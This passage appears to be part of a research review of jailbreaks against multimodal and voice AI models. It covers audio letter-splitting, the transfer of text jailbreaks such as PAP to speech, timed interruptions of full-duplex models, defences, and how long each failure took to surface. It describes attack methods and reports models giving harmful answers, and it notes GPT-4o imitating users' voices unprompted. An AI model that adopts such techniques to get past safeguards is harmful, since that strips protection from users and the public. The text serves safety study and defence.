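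Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost all harmful spoken questions. Yang and colleagues suggested that this was because Google had trained it on several modalities from the start and because it had an additional safety filter, but they could not check either explanation. They then split the harmful words into single letters in the recording and asked the model, in typed text, to put them back together. This attack succeeded 70.67% of the time on a different set of harmful requests. As with the split pictures that defeated GPT-4V, neither modality contained a complete harmful request. *ARENA* (2026) automates the search for attacks in which the typed text is safe and the harmful part is in the audio.

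### Why text jailbreaks carry over to speech

Developers train newer models to represent a spoken sentence and its typed version by similar internal vectors, so that the language model can use what it learned from text. In *The Alignment Curse* (February 2026), Chen, Yu and colleagues argued that this similarity can also help text jailbreaks work in speech. (The lead author is a different Chen from those who tested GPT-4V and SafeEnd.) If a typed jailbreak and its spoken version produce nearly the same vectors, they should produce nearly the same answers.

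Their theorem puts a number on "nearly". Let P_text and P_audio be the probabilities of an unsafe answer to a typed jailbreak and to its spoken version. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of vectors, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is 0 when they are identical. Then

|P_audio − P_text| ≤ √(δ/2).

The same network processes the vectors whether they came from text or sound, so any difference in the answers must come from a difference in the vectors. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how much a divergence of δ can change the probability of any outcome. If δ is 2 or more, the limit is at least 1 and therefore uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. If a transcription pipeline gets every word right, the language model receives the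 same text either way, so δ is 0 and every text jailbreak works just as well when spoken.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with 100 harmful requests and three published text jailbreaks, which they had a synthetic voice read aloud. PAP uses persuasion, AutoDAN-Turbo searches automatically for wording that works, and ReNeLLM hides the request in a heavily formatted text. They used StrongReject, an automatic scorer that rates each answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. These are the results on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with the largest difference that the theorem allows for each estimated divergence:

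| Jailbreak | Estimated divergence | Largest difference allowed | Typed score | Spoken score | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Both differences stay within the theorem's limits, but the divergence predicts the exact size of the drop poorly. ReNeLLM lost about as much as AutoDAN-Turbo when spoken, although its estimated divergence was 15 times larger. Chen and colleagues attributed ReNeLLM's loss to its formatting, which a synthetic voice cannot read aloud without distorting the meaning.

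Results from another open model, InteractiveOmni, also supported the theory. Its vectors for speech and text were far apart for all three jailbreaks, and PAP's score fell from 0.83 in text to 0.35 in speech. The model may have resisted spoken jailbreaks better simply because it matched speech to text less well.

The researchers also ran attacks designed for audio. The table gives average scores over five models, including the native audio version of GPT-4o, and separate scores for GPT-4o:

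| Attack | Typed, all models | Spoken, all models | Typed, GPT-4o | Spoken, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Letters in the recording (Yang and colleagues) | – | 0.62 | – | 0.58 |
| Staged dialogue | – | 0.62 | – | 0.28 |
| Fictional story (Shen and colleagues) | – | 0.24 | – | 0.06 |
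| Changes to speed, emotion or noise | – | 0.23 | – | 0.08 |

On GPT-4o, all three text jailbreaks worked better when read aloud than any attack designed for audio. Averaged over the five models, only PAP clearly beat the audio attacks. The comparison leaves out AdvWave, an attack by Kang and colleagues that uses a model's weights to compute changes to the sound, because Chen and colleagues considered only attackers without access to the weights. Their results are good evidence that developers should test ordinary text jailbreaks first in speech, but weaker evidence that attacks on the sound itself add little.

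They also considered an attacker who can only speak to the model, as with many voice assistants. They took jailbreaks that had succeeded on the open model Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other models. Spoken PAP prompts scored 0.81 on GPT-4o, compared with 0.06 for the stories. But they tried the stories on every request, whereas they had discarded the prompts that failed on Qwen3-Omni, which probably removed many of the hardest requests. The real advantage is therefore likely to be smaller, though a gap that wide is hard to explain by selection alone.

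The theorem limits differences between text and speech in both directions, so close matching carries refusals over to speech as well as jailbreaks. Plain harmful requests scored about 0.05 whether typed or spoken, and OpenAI had found in 2024 that GPT-4o's refusals also carried over to speech. The term "alignment curse" covers only the unwelcome effect, the transfer of jailbreaks. In Qwen-Audio, an older model that Yang and colleagues tested, speech and text were poorly matched, and people could get past refusals just by speaking. That usually fails in newer models, but a jailbreak that works in text will probably work in speech too.

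If this account is right, matching speech and text more closely is worth the drawbacks for a developer who can fix text jailbreaks, because each fix should also protect speech. The evidence for this account comes from comparing different models and different prompts. A stronger test would train several copies of one model to match speech and text to different degrees, then measure how much refusals and jailbreaks carry over from text to speech in each.

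### Interrupting a full-duplex model

Most research on audio jailbreaks has varied the words or the sound, for example by changing the accent or emotion, or by transforming the recording, as in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues). *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, September 2026), which covers four open full-duplex models, kept the words and the sound fixed and varied only the time at which the model received them.

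In each test, the researchers played a model one of 720 harmful requests, followed by a short recorded phrase that began an answer for the model to continue. They used the same phrase for every request. In some tests they played it about a second after the request, when the model had usually begun to speak. In others they played it as soon as the request ended, after the first words of a refusal, or once the model had finished answering. A trained classifier judged a transcript of the whole response.

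The table shows the success rates for the most effective phrase on requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. "During" means about a second after the request, and "after" means once the model had finished its answer.

| Model | AdvBench, no phrase | During | After | HarmBench, no phrase | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 6.5% | 40.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 9.4% | 48.7% | 37.9% | 14.7% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
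| FLM-Audio | 19.3% | 18.6% | 20.2% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 41.2% | 15.3% | 40.3% | 31.3% | 8.8% | 25.7% |

The phrase clearly worked on the two closely related PersonaPlex models. It starts an answer for the model to continue, which is an established text jailbreak. On AdvBench, almost three-quarters of the increase remained when the researchers waited for the model to finish, so most of the effect there did not depend on interrupting it.

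The HarmBench results further weaken the case that timing matters. HarmBench is the fairer test because Roh and colleagues picked the phrase by trying several on PersonaPlex with AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, the phrase worked slightly better after the answer than about a second after the request. Compared with waiting, an earlier interruption did a little better on PersonaPlex (25.7%) and a little worse on PersonaPlex-RL (27.0%).

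A different phrase raised FLM-Audio's rates by 10 points on AdvBench and 14 on HarmBench, but only when it came half a second after the request. The researchers estimated that FLM-Audio had started speaking by then in only about 5% of cases. So the phrase was in effect a late addition to the request, and an attacker could add it with a turn-based model too.

Interruptions made BayLing-Duplex much less likely to give a harmful answer. Roh and colleagues warned against counting this as safety, since the interruption may only have cut the answer short. Also, only the PersonaPlex models were told to refuse harmful requests. The other two models were not given this instruction, either because the software did not allow it or because it caused errors.

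The study therefore confirms part of what OpenAI's testers had noticed two years earlier, that speaking while a model answers can weaken its safeguards. How much the timing adds to the effect of the words alone seems to depend on the model and the requests. Roh and colleagues did not test GPT-Live, and they ran the four models they did test without a commercial product's filters.

### Defences and their current figures

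Since GPT-4o, OpenAI has trained the model to refuse and has also run a text filter over transcripts of what the user and the model say. Checking the model's answer is especially useful against attacks that hide a request in sound, because a harmful answer still has to be in understandable words.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live checks both the user's speech and its own during the conversation. If the system detects something unsafe, it can steer the answer, interrupt it with a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call. Users may still hear the start of an unsafe answer before the system stops it, because holding back the whole answer for checking, as a text chatbot can, would bring back the delays that native audio was meant to remove.

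OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult prompts. It took one set from real conversations that users had agreed to share and generated the other from its safety rules. The figures are the scores for safe behaviour, where 1 is perfect:

| Category | Real prompts, Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Generated prompts, Advanced Voice Mode | Generated prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
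|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Scores for illicit behaviour, the category closest to most of the jailbreak studies, improved the most on the real prompts. On the generated prompts, they improved almost as much as the scores for gore. GPT-Live-1 did worse on emotional reliance in the real prompts, though OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that free users get, scored 0.78 on emotional reliance and 0.84 on mental health in the same set.

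OpenAI built both sets of questions around the weaknesses of its existing voice models, which favours the new model in the comparison. A new model with equally common faults would still score higher if its faults were different. The gains on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97 and from 0.63 to 0.97, are probably too large for this to be the only explanation.

It is also unclear how far the real prompts test the model's handling of sound. OpenAI wrote that it transcribed the recordings and then generated the model's response, which could mean that the model received the recordings or only the transcripts. The model did receive the generated prompts as speech. Neither set of prompts measures how often GPT-Live refuses harmless requests, a figure OpenAI published for GPT-4o.

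These scores measure how the model responds to difficult prompts, including some from users who kept trying to steer it towards unsafe answers. They are not attack success rates, and they do not measure how well the model resists the jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues or Roh and colleagues used. OpenAI's testers did try altered sound on GPT-Live with the surrounding safeguards switched off. The company reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes, but it gives no numbers.

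Outside researchers have proposed ways to strengthen the models themselves. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites SARSteer, which steers an audio model towards refusal, and SEA, which uses synthetic vectors for safety training when suitable recordings are scarce. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that, for models that match speech and text closely, an easier first step is to fix the text jailbreaks and then check whether the fixes also work in speech.

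Outside researchers had difficulty testing GPT-Live at first because OpenAI launched it without a developer API. To measure an attack, they had to play recordings to the app, much as Shen and colleagues had done in 2024. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI added an update mentioning audio generated with GPT-Live through its API, so large automated tests may now be possible.

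## How long each failure took to surface, and who found it

Researchers reported some of these failures months before the affected product reached the public, and one almost a year after. Developers, academic groups and ordinary users each found some. The length of each delay depends heavily on which dates one compares, and the public record of discoveries is incomplete.

### Counting the days

For images, the earliest date belongs to an attack on an open model. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models*, submitted the first version of their work on MiniGPT-4 on 22 June 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4V broadly on 25 September. Adding the days in June, July, August and September gives

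8 + 31 + 31 + 25 = 95.

The discovery came 95 days before the release, a lag of −95 days. Willison collected the first well-dated demonstrations on GPT-4V in ChatGPT on 14 October, 19 days after the release. Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision tools, published *GPT-4 Vision Prompt Injection* (2023) two days later.

Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024. It had given Claude a 100,000-token window on 11 May 2023, and the months in between (with 29 days in February) add up to

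20 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 29 + 31 + 2 = 327.

The preview of GPT-4 Turbo is dated 6 November in its model name, 148 days before 2 April 2024. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February, 47 days before 2 April. The 47-day figure is the weakest of the three because Anthropic did not test any Google model.

Shen and colleagues published their voice attack on 29 May 2024, 16 days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o and 62 days before it began testing the native voice with subscribers. They almost certainly tested a transcription pipeline, so the first attack on native audio must be in another paper or report.

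*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, May 2024) is the best candidate for a jailbreak through sound that predates OpenAI's voice test, which it preceded by 60 to 90 days. The researchers, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, trained their own models to follow spoken instructions and then attacked them with computed changes to the sound. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average when the attackers had the target's weights, and 10% of the time when they transferred an attack from another model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already used sound for prompt injection in July 2023, in an attack on PandaGPT.

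| Capability and failure | Release date used | Discovery date used | Days between | Finder | Kind of finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: jailbreaks in screenshots | GPT-4V in ChatGPT, 25 September 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 0 | OpenAI | Developer, before release |
| Images: computed jailbreak | GPT-4V in ChatGPT, 25 September 2023 | 22 June 2023 | −95 | Qi and colleagues | Academic group |
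| Images: written instructions, on Bard | Image input in Bard, 13 July 2023 | 14 July 2023 | +1 | Rehberger | Independent user |
| Images: written instructions, on GPT-4V | GPT-4V in ChatGPT, 25 September 2023 | 14 October 2023 | +19 | Users quoted by Willison | Independent users |
| Long context: many-shot jailbreaking | Claude with 100,000 tokens, 11 May 2023 | 2 April 2024 | +327 | Anthropic | Developer, after release |
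| Long context: many-shot jailbreaking | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 | 2 April 2024 | +148 | Anthropic | Another developer |
| Long context: many-shot jailbreaking | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | 2 April 2024 | +47 | Anthropic | Another developer |
| Voice: fictional stories | GPT-4o's native voice, 30 July 2024 | 29 May 2024 | −62 | Shen and colleagues | Academic group |
| Voice: computed changes to speech | GPT-4o's native voice, 30 July 2024 | May 2024 | −90 to −60 | Peri and colleagues | Another developer |
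| Voice: noise and interruptions | GPT-4o's native voice, 30 July 2024 | 8 August 2024 | +9 | OpenAI and its testers | Developer, before release |

The lag in the last row is positive because OpenAI published its safety report nine days after the voice test began, though it probably found the problem before the release.

### How far the answer moves

Changing only the release date can turn a long delay into an early warning:

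| Discovery | Earliest release date | Days | Latest release date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed images, 22 June 2023 | GPT-4V announced, 14 March 2023 | +100 | GPT-4V in ChatGPT, 25 September 2023 | −95 |
| Written instructions on GPT-4V, 14 October 2023 | GPT-4V announced, 14 March 2023 | +214 | GPT-4V in ChatGPT, 25 September 2023 | +19 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2 April 2024 | Claude with 100,000 tokens, 11 May 2023 | +327 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 February 2024 | +47 |
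| Fictional stories by voice, 29 May 2024 | ChatGPT's first voice mode announced, 25 September 2023 | +247 | Native voice for all Plus subscribers, 24 September 2024 | −118 |

The figure for the voice study changes the most, by 365 days. If Shen and colleagues tested the transcription pipeline, the relevant product could be ChatGPT's original voice mode, which OpenAI announced with image input in September 2023. But the pipeline's language model was new, so 16 days, counted from the announcement of GPT-4o, is probably the fairest figure for what they tested.

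A developer's schedule also affects the lag. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI postponed its voice test by a month. Without that delay, the lag for the voice study would have been about −30 days instead of −62, even though the researchers' work would have been the same.

The discovery date is just as open to interpretation. If Anthropic's researchers already had their main result when they consulted OpenAI's model documentation on 28 January 2024, the lag from Gemini 1.5 Pro is −18 days rather than +47. If a theoretical warning counts as a discovery, the date could be April 2023, when Wolf and colleagues presented their theorem, before any of the three long context windows in the table existed.

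With this much choice, the same record can support opposite trends. For images, long context and voice, in that order, one can select lags of 214, 148 and 16 days and conclude that people are finding failures faster, or select lags of −95, 47 and 247 days and conclude that they are getting slower. Even with fixed rules for selecting lags, three unrelated numbers will steadily rise or fall one time in three by chance.

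### How long users were exposed

The time users were exposed to an unreported failure runs from limited access to the first public report of that class of failure on a released product. The publication date is the right end point here, even if the finder knew earlier, because users cannot protect themselves against something they have not heard of.

By this rule, the failure involving written instructions in pictures went unreported for one day after Bard accepted images. ChatGPT's users never had image input while the failure was unreported, because Rehberger had published his result 73 days before they got it. The 19 days in the table are how long it took someone to confirm a known failure on a new product. People who tried GPT-4V through Be My Eyes from March 2023 had image input for up to 122 days before the failure was reported, but there were fewer than 200 of them at the time.

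Anthropic published its paper on many-shot jailbreaking 327 days after it released Claude's 100,000-token window, though it had briefed other developers earlier. The first paper on jailbreaks with a few examples had appeared in the same month as the window, but a company that read it and tried the attack would have been wrongly reassured, because eight examples hardly ever got Claude 2.0 to answer a malicious request.

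Failures involving noise and interruptions in GPT-4o's native voice took nine days to surface. During that time, OpenAI offered the voice only to a small group of subscribers.

Who was at risk during these periods depended on the failure. An unreported prompt injection puts users at risk directly. Many-shot jailbreaking mainly exposed companies that had built products on the models, and anyone an attacker might have harmed with the answers, so its 327-day period did not endanger someone who used Claude to summarise novels in 2023.

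### Why the recorded lags are unreliable

The delay between discovering a failure and publishing it varies. OpenAI's outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. If they discovered that noise and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards, they did so about 30 to 151 days before the voice test, and the lag of +9 in the table should be negative.

Shen and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, but they made their discovery at most 16 days before publication, because GPT-4o had been available for only that long. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the equivalent gap for many-shot jailbreaking. Anthropic credits Ethan Perez, one of its researchers, with helping to obtain the "initial positive results", but does not say when that was.

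Some people find a failure and never publish it. Anthropic wrote that others might already have discovered many-shot jailbreaking independently. An attacker with a working method has reason to keep it secret, and a company may fix a flaw without mentioning it. Unpublished discoveries, like late publication, make the recorded lags longer than the true ones.

Failures that nobody has found yet make the average time to discovery look shorter than it is. In an invented example, a product has five flaws, which people discover after 20, 60, 150, 500 and 1,200 days. After one year, people know of only three, with an average lag of 77 days, while the average for all five is 386 days.

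This also makes failures in newer products seem to surface faster. OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July 2026, so no lag recorded for it by 7 October could exceed 91 days. Claude's 100,000-token window had been available for more than three times as long when Anthropic published its attack.

The failures people remember are not a random sample either, since they tend to have a name, a striking success rate and a well-known product as the target. A less prominent paper can change the date of a discovery. AdvWave, an attack on speech models that *AudioJailbreak* (2025) cites, dates from December 2024. If it were the first computed attack on such models, the lag from OpenAI's voice test would be at least +124 days. But Peri and colleagues' study came earlier, so the lag is −60 days or less.

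Incident databases can have the same problems. The OECD's incident monitor dates its entry *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024) to 2 April 2024, the day Anthropic published. A lag based on that date would again be 327 days, with the same bias. The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, also lists Google DeepMind's models among those affected, although Anthropic's researchers had written that they could not evaluate those models.

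To compare lags, researchers would need separate dates for the first internal finding, the private warning to the developer, the publication and each stage of the product's release. They would also need data on minor failures and on those that developers fixed before release. Companies hold most of that information.

### What developers and outsiders found

Before both releases, OpenAI converted its existing text tests to the new kind of input, which is an easy way to find failures that have a text equivalent. Pre-release testing also revealed problems without one, including GPT-4o imitating a user's voice without being asked.

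OpenAI reduced several failures before most users could encounter them. When asked to identify a speaker by voice, an early version of GPT-4o refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, while the released version refused 98%. Accuracy also rose from 60% to 84% on questions about a speaker's personal traits, where the model should decline to guess someone's intelligence but may cautiously describe an accent. Few people would list these failures as discoveries, because no outsider published an embarrassing example. Any comparison based on famous failures gives developers too little credit for the work they do before release.

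Outsiders were the first to publish several attacks on GPT-4V that OpenAI's preparations had not stopped, including near-invisible instructions and forbidden words split between pictures. OpenAI already knew about the flaw that leaked chat data, but outsiders showed that a picture could trigger it.

OpenAI expected the public to find things its testers had missed. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Axios that the company had done a great deal of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but still had to broaden access and "see what weird things people do with it" (*ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions*, 2024).

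A rough calculation supports her. If 100 testers worked every day for 120 days, they would do 12,000 days of testing. A million users who each tried the model for one day would do about 83 times as much. Trained testers are more systematic and look for more serious problems, but they can't match the variety of things that a million users try.

Having many testers does not guarantee that someone will find a jailbreak, however. The 16,000 Be My Eyes testers produced no published jailbreak, presumably because they wanted descriptions of their surroundings and had no reason to attack the model. Many ChatGPT subscribers enjoyed trying to trick it. An attack with a picture also took only an image editor and a few minutes, and anyone could see immediately whether it had worked.

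Many-shot jailbreaking was harder for outsiders to find. The plain version did not work on the ChatGPT or Claude websites, which excluded most of the people who had found the image attacks so quickly. It also needed very long prompts with hundreds of harmful examples. An outside group testing 256 requests in each of four categories, at about 70,000 tokens per prompt, would have to pay for around 72 million tokens for the longest prompts alone.

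Anthropic generated its examples with a model that was not available to the public, but noted that people could write them by hand or use a similar open model. An outside group with API access could therefore have found the basic attack.

Access to the model's probabilities was a more important advantage. Anthropic's researchers could see a harmful answer becoming more likely before the attack first succeeded, while an outsider who tried eight examples and got only refusals would have had little reason to try 128. The researchers could also compare five sizes of the same model and track how well the attack worked at different stages of training, which outsiders could not do with Claude.

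The label "developer" omits the team members from outside Anthropic. Rajashree Agrawal of Constellation, a research organisation, led the tests on HarmBench and designed the experiments on how varied the examples had to be. Three other outside researchers ran the tests on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Anthropic's contribution was decisive for the explanation and the attempted repairs, but outside researchers produced most of the evidence that the attack worked on several companies' models.

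### What researchers could learn without the new capability

Qi and colleagues used MiniGPT-4, a model that anyone could download, to show that a computed image could override a model's refusals. They did not need GPT-4V, and a single A100, a graphics processor for data centres, was enough for all their evaluations. They noted that one person could compute such an image and share it with others who had no technical knowledge. Their tests on MiniGPT-4 could not show whether the same image would work on a closed commercial model.

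Instructions written in an image worked only on models that could read well. LLaVA and PandaGPT did not follow them, but Bard did. Researchers could therefore discover this failure without OpenAI's model, and a developer could have treated the result on Bard as a warning about its own product.

With long contexts, researchers could learn the principle from short prompts, such as those that made Claude 2.0 insult people. A developer could also have measured how the probability of a harmful answer changed over the roughly 26 long examples that fit into Claude's old 9,000-token window, and extended the curve. The forecast would have been rough, and only a full-length prompt could show how often Claude 2.0 would answer malicious requests.

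Researchers can also prepare much of a voice test before the voice product exists. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes two sets of test prompts, JALMBench and AJailBench, made by having a synthetic voice read known text jailbreaks aloud. To test the effects of pitch, accent or emotion, researchers need a model that processes sound directly, but an open research model is enough for a first attempt. Testing a transcription pipeline could not have revealed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices.

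Developers can also learn of a risk to a newer product from an older one. In August 2024, 699 days before it released the full-duplex GPT-Live, OpenAI reported that interruptions could weaken GPT-4o's safeguards.
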